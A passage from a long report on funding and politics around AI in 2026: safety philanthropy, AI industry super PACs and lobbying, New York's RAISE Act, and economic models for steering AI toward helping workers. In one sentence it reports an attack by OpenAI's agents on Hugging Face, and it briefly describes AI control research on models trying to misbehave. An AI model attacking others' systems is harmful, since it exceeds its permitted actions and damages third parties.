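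Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funds academic research. The aims in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include overseeing systems too capable for people to check directly. One of its projects is a step towards a "Cautious Scientist AI", an idea similar to the one Yoshua Bengio is pursuing at LawZero.

Ten foundations, among them Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, started a joint fund called Humanity AI. The fund wants communities, including workers, artists and students, to help decide how people build and use AI (Humanity AI, 2026).

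The OpenAI Foundation is by far the richest of the six. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares or rights to them, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports its recent grant approvals.

| Funder | Latest sums | Main aims | Figures from |
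|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026, for AI safety, security and field-building | Preventing catastrophes from advanced AI | Coefficient Giving |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9 million in 2025 and $20–40 million expected in 2026, mostly for AI | Humanity's long-term survival | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Future of Life Institute | A gift worth about $665 million in 2021, which it can spend over many years | Preventing extreme risks, partly through campaigns | Its tax return |
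| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million for 27 AI safety projects, announced in 2025 | Basic science of trustworthy AI | Its announcement |
| Humanity AI | $500 million planned over five years | Education, work, arts and culture | Humanity AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $41 million in 2025 and $1 billion approved in the eight months to December 2026 | Curing disease, jobs, and preparing society for AI | Slashdot, TMTPost |

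US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is a public charity. Under that rule, it would have to spend over $8 billion annually. It recently approved $1 billion, about 0.6 per cent of its assets, and had paid out only several hundred million by December. It started 2025 with just $14 million on hand, so it could not have given away billions that year, but a shortage of funds is a weaker justification now.

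### Extinction, jobs or disease

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving will lead alignment research. By comparison, Humanity AI's first round of grants totalled $8 million, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Timnit Gebru's DAIR received $500,000 of that, as did groups working on civil liberties, journalism and students' rights.

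That gap supports the complaint that extinction gets more attention than present harms, at least from donors. It doesn't show that funding for one reduces funding for the other, because Moskovitz and the Ford Foundation would probably not have funded each other's choices. Humanity AI plans to spend an average of $100 million a year, which would narrow the gap.

When an applicant's project relies on AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to open ones. That makes sense for a school or union that wants control over its own tools, but it can conflict with the aims of people who worry about catastrophe, many of whom fear that nobody could withdraw a dangerous open model.

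The OpenAI Foundation spreads its money more widely. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, repeated a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience", its name for protecting society against the dangers of AI. Its announcements since then include these:

| Purpose | Sum | Announced or described by |
|---|---|---|
| Research on jobs and "economic futures" | $250 million | An interview reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation |
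| AI resilience | Over $130 million | Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI* |
| Open datasets for medical science | Over $125 million | Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health* |
| Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | Zaremba |
| 163 community non-profits | $50 million | OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) |

Resilience makes up about a fifth of the total and covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, writes that the company's early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now considers alignment only one part of the work.

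Coefficient Giving also funds AI work unrelated to catastrophic risk. In 2026 it offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) notes that the call was not for building new medical AI tools.

### Small sums beside company budgets

In early 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on AI. Alphabet forecast $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. The three companies' plans total more than 200 times the roughly $2.1 billion a year that Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, Humanity AI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together are giving or promising. However, most of the companies' money buys data centres, and little of it competes directly with the grants.

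Donors can't outspend the companies. CSET's five-year grant was less than 0.1 per cent of Amazon's planned spending for 2026. But a policy study mostly costs a few salaries, so a small grant can cover it. Small grants can also pay for work that a company has no reason to fund, such as a critical report on its own products, or work that nobody would trust if the company paid for it.

Technical research tends to cost more. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for more computing power and for higher salaries, because grantees compete with AI companies for the same people. It plans to give Redwood Research, a small safety laboratory, more than $70 million over two years.

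### Evidence of effect

Training programmes provide some of the best career data. MATS, which has relied heavily on grants from Open Philanthropy, pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for a few months. In a 2024 survey, 78 per cent of the alumni who replied said they were working on alignment. However, fewer than half replied, and those who had left the field were probably less interested in answering.

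Some ideas funded by donors have changed what AI companies do. METR, which depends on donations, helped develop the safety frameworks that leading AI companies have published. Redwood pioneered research on AI control, which aims to get useful and safe work from a model even if it is trying to misbehave. According to Coefficient Giving, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The investigation needed people who understood frontier models and didn't work for OpenAI, and donors had funded some of these people for years.

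Much of this evidence comes from the people who gave or received the money. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its spending is only a proxy for what it achieves.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a donor pays for a study that another donor had a 60 per cent chance of funding otherwise. The first donor can claim only 40 per cent of the study's value, plus 60 per cent of the value of whatever the second donor does with the money it saves. Nobody knows the real probability, and an organisation that wants another grant has an incentive to underestimate it.

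Medical research offers a better test. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed one. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, probably because many of the scientists who missed out found other funding.

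AI safety had far fewer donors when Open Philanthropy entered the field, so its early grants probably made more difference than a typical medical grant. As more money arrives, each new grant is likely to matter less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of groups that could use more than Jaan Tallinn gave them, and researchers could use it to help measure how much grants matter by following the groups just above and below the funding cutoff. But there are only a few dozen of these groups, and a single success, such as a new law, could outweigh all the other results.

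### A few donors set the agenda

MIRI's first fundraiser in six years shows how much a single donor can matter. It raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal, with $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz then gave $10 million, almost three times that total, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

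Researchers who depend on so few donors may avoid questions those donors find unimportant, and they have good reason not to criticise them in public. This dependence is also a political weakness. Several of the largest donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the Trump White House has attacked the movement. The White House can use these ties to dismiss safety research without discussing it.

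Donors also influence what the public reads. A Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement is spending $10 million on journalism about AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Humanity AI has given the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to train and equip reporters to cover it. Newspapers have less money for specialist reporting than they once did, so the grants may produce stories nobody else would pay for, though editors should still tell readers who funded them.

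The best reply to the criticism that funding is concentrated among a few donors is that hardly anyone else was willing to fund this work in its early years. That was a strong defence in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute used a donation from Elon Musk to run one of the first grant programmes in AI safety. It is weaker now that Coefficient Giving can spend $1 billion a year. Adding donors would address the criticism only if they had different priorities, as the donors behind Humanity AI do.

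### Funders with stakes in AI companies

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested, so the people behind three of the six funders put money into the same AI company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky was then engaged to Daniela Amodei, a relationship Open Philanthropy disclosed when it made the grant. She later co-founded Anthropic, where he now works.

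An investor can sincerely want a company to be safe, and may give away the profits. But one who believes the most responsible company should stay ahead will probably prefer to fund research that helps that company rather than a campaign to shut it down. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, is evidence that investors don't always follow this pattern.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, since almost everything it owns is a stake in OpenAI. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models. If one of these institutions found a flaw that reduced OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, the foundation would lose about $17 billion, more than 100 times the value of its first resilience grants. The foundation could reduce the conflict by giving the money for evaluations to an outside body and letting that body choose the evaluators.

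Jacob Trefethen, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's science programme, came from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw grants for science and health. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* suggested that the community most vocal about catastrophic AI risk was now helping OpenAI distribute its money. Given his background, though, his move is weak evidence of how the foundation will treat AI risk.

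Anthropic is creating a similar problem on a smaller scale. In October 2026 it announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund for the public benefit. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) valued those shares at $48 billion, while Olson put them at $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. The fund will be a company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic says it won't use the shares for lobbying or political donations, which rules out the most obvious abuse, but a think tank hoping for a grant may still hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

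AI companies also fund outside researchers directly. OpenAI announced a six-month safety fellowship on 6 April 2026, hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fellowship provides money, mentors and computing power, and that participants usually publish their work. These programmes give outsiders resources they could rarely afford, but the company chooses the fellows. Fellows who leave after six months also can't replace a permanent team with the standing to object to a launch.

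In August, OpenAI gave grants to 14 outside projects on AI policy. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* invites the grantees to test and challenge proposals the company published in April. This is better than paying for praise, but the debate still starts from OpenAI's ideas.

### Paid fellows in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays fellows with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the institute and that some fellows worked in offices involved in writing AI rules. Critics saw the fellowships as a way for one billionaire's concerns to reach lawmakers without lobbying.

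Horizon replied that its funders don't choose the fellows or where they work, and that it doesn't tell fellows what to think. Congressional offices have few people who understand AI, so a legislator who refused fellows might have to rely on company lobbyists. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through a scientific association.

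Funding fellowships can have an effect even if nobody gives the fellows instructions. If a programme mainly attracts people who fear catastrophe, staff in their offices will hear more about catastrophe than about biased hiring software. Published lists of fellows and funders would let voters see the pattern. Congress could also pay for its own experts, as it did until it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

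### Safety research that speeds up AI

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, trained AI systems by asking people which of two attempts at a task was better. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later helped turn language models into ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, argued in 2023 that the work had accelerated AI only modestly, because companies would soon have found something similar. His argument is plausible, but it is another claim about what would have happened anyway, and if it is right, safety researchers also deserve less credit for the method.

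Epoch AI raises a similar concern. Coefficient Giving is granting it $68 million over three years to track AI progress, more than double its support over the previous four years. Epoch's data help governments see how fast models are improving. But its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu left to build Mechanize, an automation start-up. OpenAI also paid for Epoch's mathematics test, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, after it had published the test. Coefficient Giving could require grantees to disclose company funding promptly, though it can hardly forbid their staff to start companies.

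## Election spending and lobbying

US charities may not support or oppose candidates for office, so donors and companies that want to influence who writes AI law need other channels. They can spend money during elections to help friendly candidates and make hostile ones nervous, or pay lobbyists to argue with legislators and officials over the text of a bill.

### The Fairshake model

Most of the election money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them. They date from 2010, when US courts, including the Supreme Court in *Citizens United*, lifted limits on independent political spending. The Intercept (2026) noted that voters may not learn for months who paid for a super PAC's adverts.

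The AI industry copied its method of election spending from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by crypto firms, built a very large reserve and used it to attack candidates who wanted strict rules and to reward allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). It spent more than $133 million in the 2024 elections (The Nation, 2026). One of its targets, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, lost his seat. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that year that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (quoted in White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

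The adverts often don't mention AI, because voters care more about other issues. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that before a Texas primary in March 2026, a group funded by the AI industry spent about $372,000 on an advert that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and didn't explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination, and he presumably knows that the group supported him.

An attack on one candidate can also influence hundreds of others. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White described the spending as largely a message to politicians who might be thinking of taking a position on AI regulation. If the threat works, the group may never have to carry it out. The group's influence is therefore very hard to measure, because nobody can count the bills that legislators were afraid to introduce.

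### Leading the Future and Public First

Two rival networks brought this method to AI. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

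Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and objects to Congress blocking state laws without replacing them with adequate protections. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit, Public First Action, according to WYSU (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the gift on elections.

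Even under that condition, a group that receives $20 million for public education can spend its other donations on campaigns. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, so outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened. According to the same article, both networks support some rules for AI and partly agree on protecting children online. They mainly disagree about whether federal law should override state law.

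According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules.

AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and non-profits by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. The 2026 election results suggest that drowning out voters is harder than either the donors or the center assumed.

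### The New York 12th District primary

The largest fight between the networks was over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat that the party was almost certain to win. In November 2025 Leading the Future promised to stop him.

Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, 42 per cent of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries nationwide. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him, and Public First spent more than that supporting him. Other groups that favour AI regulation also helped Bores, including one funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor. Including these groups, supporters of regulation spent about $19 million on Bores, and both sides together spent $27 million, according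 to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

On 23 June Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so Leading the Future's adverts may have made little difference. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you".

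Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, but the winner, Lasher, supports it too. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, also wants a moratorium on new data centres. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

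### Whether the attack backfired

According to Bot Mutiny, Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

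The attack made Bores famous, but it probably doesn't explain all of his rise, since he also had months to campaign and $19 million of advertising in his favor. Both men have an interest in telling the story this way, as Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress pointed out when he told Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

It is even less clear that the race made voters care about AI. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had grown in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Data centres and fears about jobs could explain that increase even if Bores had no effect.

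The behaviour of Leading the Future and its backers is better evidence that the attack went badly. Its spokespeople didn't celebrate Bores's defeat, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate the same way. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, claims that pressure from his side made OpenAI distance itself from the network. Stan reports that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

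### The November 2026 results

Democrats won control of Congress in November, while super PACs that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to a count Stan cites from White's tracker. Crypto groups spent $170 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

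News reports often combined spending by AI and crypto groups, which made the AI industry's losses look bigger than they were. The morning after the election, White calculated that these groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. Over $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a return to the Senate.

AI groups mostly avoided close general elections. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested ones. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. White's race-by-race results make it possible to separate the two industries:

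| Race | AI money | Crypto money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | $810,000 for Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | – | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Over $200,000 for Marques or against his opponent | Marques lost |
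| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary; $612,000 against her from a group that wants stronger AI rules | – | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican); $977,000 from Larsen's group for Manny Rutinel (Democrat), in the primary | – | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | About $13.9 million for Ricketts or against his opponent | Ricketts won |
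| Ohio Senate | – | Over $64 million for Jon Husted (Republican) or against Brown | Husted lost |

The AI groups spent more on South Carolina's general election than on any other competitive one. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, more than White does. Annie Andrews, who ran against Graham, called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname probably hurt Graham, since voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day.

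Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", because Marques, whom it had supported, also lost. Nearly all the losers in the table were Republicans in a year when Democrats did well, and many of them might have lost even if AI companies had spent nothing.

### Why a 92 per cent win rate means little

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told a crypto newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. White sorted the races by how close they were and got a slightly different total:

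| Type of race | Races | Won by Fairshake's side |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 84 |

Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of which went to candidates who lost. Someone who picked the favourite in the first 74 races and tossed a coin for the other 18 would have been right 83 times on average, one fewer than Fairshake. Coin tosses would produce ten or more correct guesses out of 18 about 41 per cent of the time.

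A poor win rate wouldn't prove that the money was wasted, either. A group that backed only candidates who were slightly behind could lose most of its races and still have gained votes in every one. To measure a group's influence, researchers need to estimate how each candidate would have done without its money.

Spending on safe seats may also be meant to reward loyalty, which White thinks is part of why Fairshake does it. Legislators who would have won anyway may still be grateful for the support.

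### What research finds about campaign money

To separate the effect of money from that of candidate quality, the economist Steven Levitt studied US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) compares changes in their spending with changes in their votes. An extra $100,000, worth more then than now, gained a challenger only about 0.3 percentage points of the vote.

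Experiments support the same conclusion. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election, because most voters already follow their party. Most of the experiments tested methods such as canvassing and mail, so there is less evidence on television adverts.

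Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and many are little known, so AI groups may have been sensible to spend so much on them. Crypto groups also did better in primaries, with $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs going to winners. But Fortune (2026) reported that both industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries in March.

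Money has a less obvious effect on what politicians do in office. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere et al., 2003) reviews about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four, donations had either no statistically significant effect on votes or the opposite effect from the one expected. Donors may support legislators who already agree with them, which makes it look as if the money changed the legislators' minds.

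Donations seem to help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they were told to expect donors.

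None of these studies tests whether an expensive attack on one candidate frightens other politicians, the effect Fairshake and Leading the Future were counting on. The evidence is still mostly anecdotal. For example, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign and won his race for the state Senate in June.

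### Lobbying totals

Lobbyists meet legislators and their staff, explain how a clause would affect their clients, and often suggest different wording. Much of this work concerns details that voters never see. Lobbying is also cheaper than an election campaign. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $37 million on federal lobbying from the beginning of 2024 to September 2026. That is less than half of what AI super PACs spent on one set of elections. The three companies spent about half of the $37 million in 2026.

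More recent figures for individual companies come from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | About $7.5 million, up 61 per cent on a year earlier | POGO |
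| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million | Digi.no |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million | Digi.no |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million, almost three times as much as a year earlier | Digi.no |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million, almost double | Digi.no |

Anthropic lobbies for some AI laws and outspent OpenAI in the first half of the year, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for safer AI, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The lobbying totals include lobbying on subjects such as government contracts and data centres, and leave out lobbying in the states, which have passed most of the AI safety laws so far.

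Research suggests lobbying rarely decides whether a bill passes. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak connection between a side's resources and its success. On most issues nothing changed, which favoured whoever was defending the existing rules. At the federal level, this helps companies that want no new AI law and makes Anthropic's task harder.

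Lobbying can be worth paying for even if its effect is small. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimates that spending on lobbying over energy legislation changed a policy's chance of passing only very slightly, but that the average return was over 130 per cent because so much was at stake. If an AI law would cost a company $2 billion, for example, lobbying that cuts its chance of passing by half a percentage point is worth $10 million. That is more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on lobbying in their record quarter.

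### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, the bill that made Bores a target, is the best-documented case of an AI bill changing under industry pressure. The New York legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing a model if their own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

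After failing to stop the bill in the legislature, industry groups such as NetChoice lobbied the governor, Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after legislators have passed it. Leading the Future campaigned on the bill for three months and donated to Hochul's re-election, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The American Prospect reported that technology interests also held fundraisers for her in the weeks before she acted on it.

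In December Hochul crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text taken almost word for word from California's SB 53, according to sources cited in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (Axios, 2025). SB 53, which legislators had softened after industry complaints, doesn't ban the release of dangerous models. New York's legislators then won back some of what they had lost, City & State (2025) reported. For example, companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the privacy association IAPP, which attributes the changes partly to industry pressure.

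Company pressure probably wasn't the only reason for Governor Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act. Her version went further than New York's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked for, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. She said she wanted the same standard as California. President Trump was also preparing an executive order against state AI laws, which gave her another reason to avoid standing out.

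According to Fox News, Bores thought Leading the Future's campaign against him was also meant to make Hochul fear becoming its next target. If he was right, the threat may have achieved more before the primary than $8 million of adverts did during it. Hochul still signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but without the ban on releasing dangerous models, the clause that would have restricted the companies most.

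## Taxes, subsidies and prizes that change what gets invented

A government can steer AI development by taxing some inventions, subsidising others or promising to buy things that nobody else is paying for. Developers can still build what they want if they pay the tax or forgo the money. Economists have worked out these methods most fully for the question of whether AI will replace workers or make them more valuable.

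### When profit favours the wrong invention

A company buys a tool if the tool saves or earns more than it costs. Wages are a cost, so the company can gain by cutting them even if it produces nothing extra.

Suppose a firm pays a technician $40 an hour because she knows its equipment well, although her next best job would pay $25. A machine could do her work for $30 an hour, so the firm saves $10 an hour by replacing her. But if her pay in the other job matches what she would produce there, society spends $30 an hour on a machine to free labour worth $25. The technician loses $15 an hour, $5 more than the firm saves.

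*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites evidence that firms aim automation at jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. US taxes also favour automation. *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that after the 2017 tax cuts the effective tax rate was over 25 per cent on labour but only about 5 per cent on software and equipment. It calculates that a better balance would raise employment by about 4 per cent.

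Developers build what these firms want to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI companies also favour automation out of habit and belief. The companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and many of their researchers regard AGI as the field's highest goal, so a tool for electricians looks like a distraction to them. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an authoritative estimate of how much AI work goes into replacing people and how much into helping them.

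### Directed technical change

Directed technical change is the economic theory of how prices, taxes and subsidies affect which technologies people invent. John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when wages rise relative to other costs, inventors look for ways to save labour. In papers from 1998 and 2002, Acemoglu added market size to the theory. Inventors earn more when their technology helps produce something expensive, which favours technologies for scarce workers or materials, but they also earn more when many people can use it, which favours technologies for abundant workers or materials.

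American universities produced far more graduates in the 1970s, which should have lowered graduates' pay relative to everyone else's, but from about 1980 their pay advantage grew. Acemoglu attributes this to the market-size effect. He argues that the additional graduates created a larger market for the machines and software that graduates use, and that the resulting inventions made graduates more productive.

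Taxes and subsidies steer invention by changing which inventions are most profitable. They may not have to be permanent, because inventors build on earlier work (a form of path dependence). In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu and three co-authors showed that temporary taxes and research subsidies can permanently redirect invention from dirty to clean technology if the two are close enough substitutes. Once clean technology is good enough, inventors prefer to work on it without further taxes or subsidies.

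### The Korinek and Stiglitz model

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when a government should accept a less productive technology because it is better for workers. They set out the basic equations in an earlier version of the paper (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021).

Each person *i* in the model owns some labour, some capital or both, written ℓᵢ, and gets satisfaction *u*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ) from consuming an amount *c*ᵢ. Firms combine everyone's labour and capital, ℓ, to produce output

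*y* = *F*(ℓ; *A*)

where *A* describes the technology they use. Doubling all the labour and capital doubles output. Firms compete, so a worker's wage equals what one more unit of labour would add to output, and the same applies to capital. The choice of *A* therefore decides how much firms produce and who receives it.

Left alone, firms choose the *A* that gives the highest output. A government that could redistribute money at no cost would want the same *A*, because it could maximise output first and share it out afterwards. If it can't redistribute at all, it has to consider what each technology does to each person's income. It gives each person a weight θᵢ and keeps adjusting *A* until

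Σ θᵢ × *u*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ) × (change in *i*'s income from a small change in *A*) = 0

The term *u*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ) is the extra satisfaction person *i* gets from one more dollar, which is higher for poorer people. The government can reach this result by subsidising technologies that raise the earnings of people who value an extra dollar most, and taxing technologies that lower those earnings.

In one application, firms divide tasks between machines and people, and workers' share of output equals the share of tasks they do. Suppose capital makes up 40 per cent of the economy's resources and labour 60 per cent. Output is then highest when machines do 40 per cent of the tasks. If that output is 100, workers get 60 and owners 40. If the government limits automation to 30 per cent of tasks, output falls to 97.9, but workers get 68.5 and owners 29.4. Workers' income rises by 14 per cent, while total output falls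 by only 2 per cent. But the calculation keeps capital fixed, and owners who had lost over a quarter of their income would probably invest less.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) also study a tax on robots that can do exactly what workers do. If a robot does an hour's work for $15, no employer will pay a person more than $15 for it. A $3 tax on that hour of robot work raises the ceiling to $18 but makes production more expensive, so the tax is worthwhile only if the government gives workers' incomes enough weight relative to owners'.

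In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek says an innovation is good for workers when it makes people more productive instead of replacing them, much of the value it creates goes to labour, and the workers who gain are relatively poor. Demand also matters, because if a tool doubles what each worker produces, customers have to buy twice as much to keep the same number of people employed.

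A tool that helps workers can still lower their pay if demand for their labour doesn't keep up. According to Korinek and Stiglitz, most research assumes that firms can't easily substitute machines for labour, or labour for machines. Under that assumption, doubling each worker's output creates a glut of labour and lowers wages, while better machines raise wages because firms need more people to work with them. Korinek and Stiglitz think ride-hailing apps may have created such a glut of drivers by making them more efficient.

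### An example with two tools

Suppose a developer can build either a tool that automates a job or one that assists the people who do it.

| | Automating tool | Assisting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' gain | 140 | 40 |
| Workers' gain | −30 | 60 |
| Total gain | 110 | 100 |
| Developer's earnings, at a tenth of the total | 11 | 10 |
| Gain with owners weighted 0.5 and workers 1.5 | 25 | 110 |

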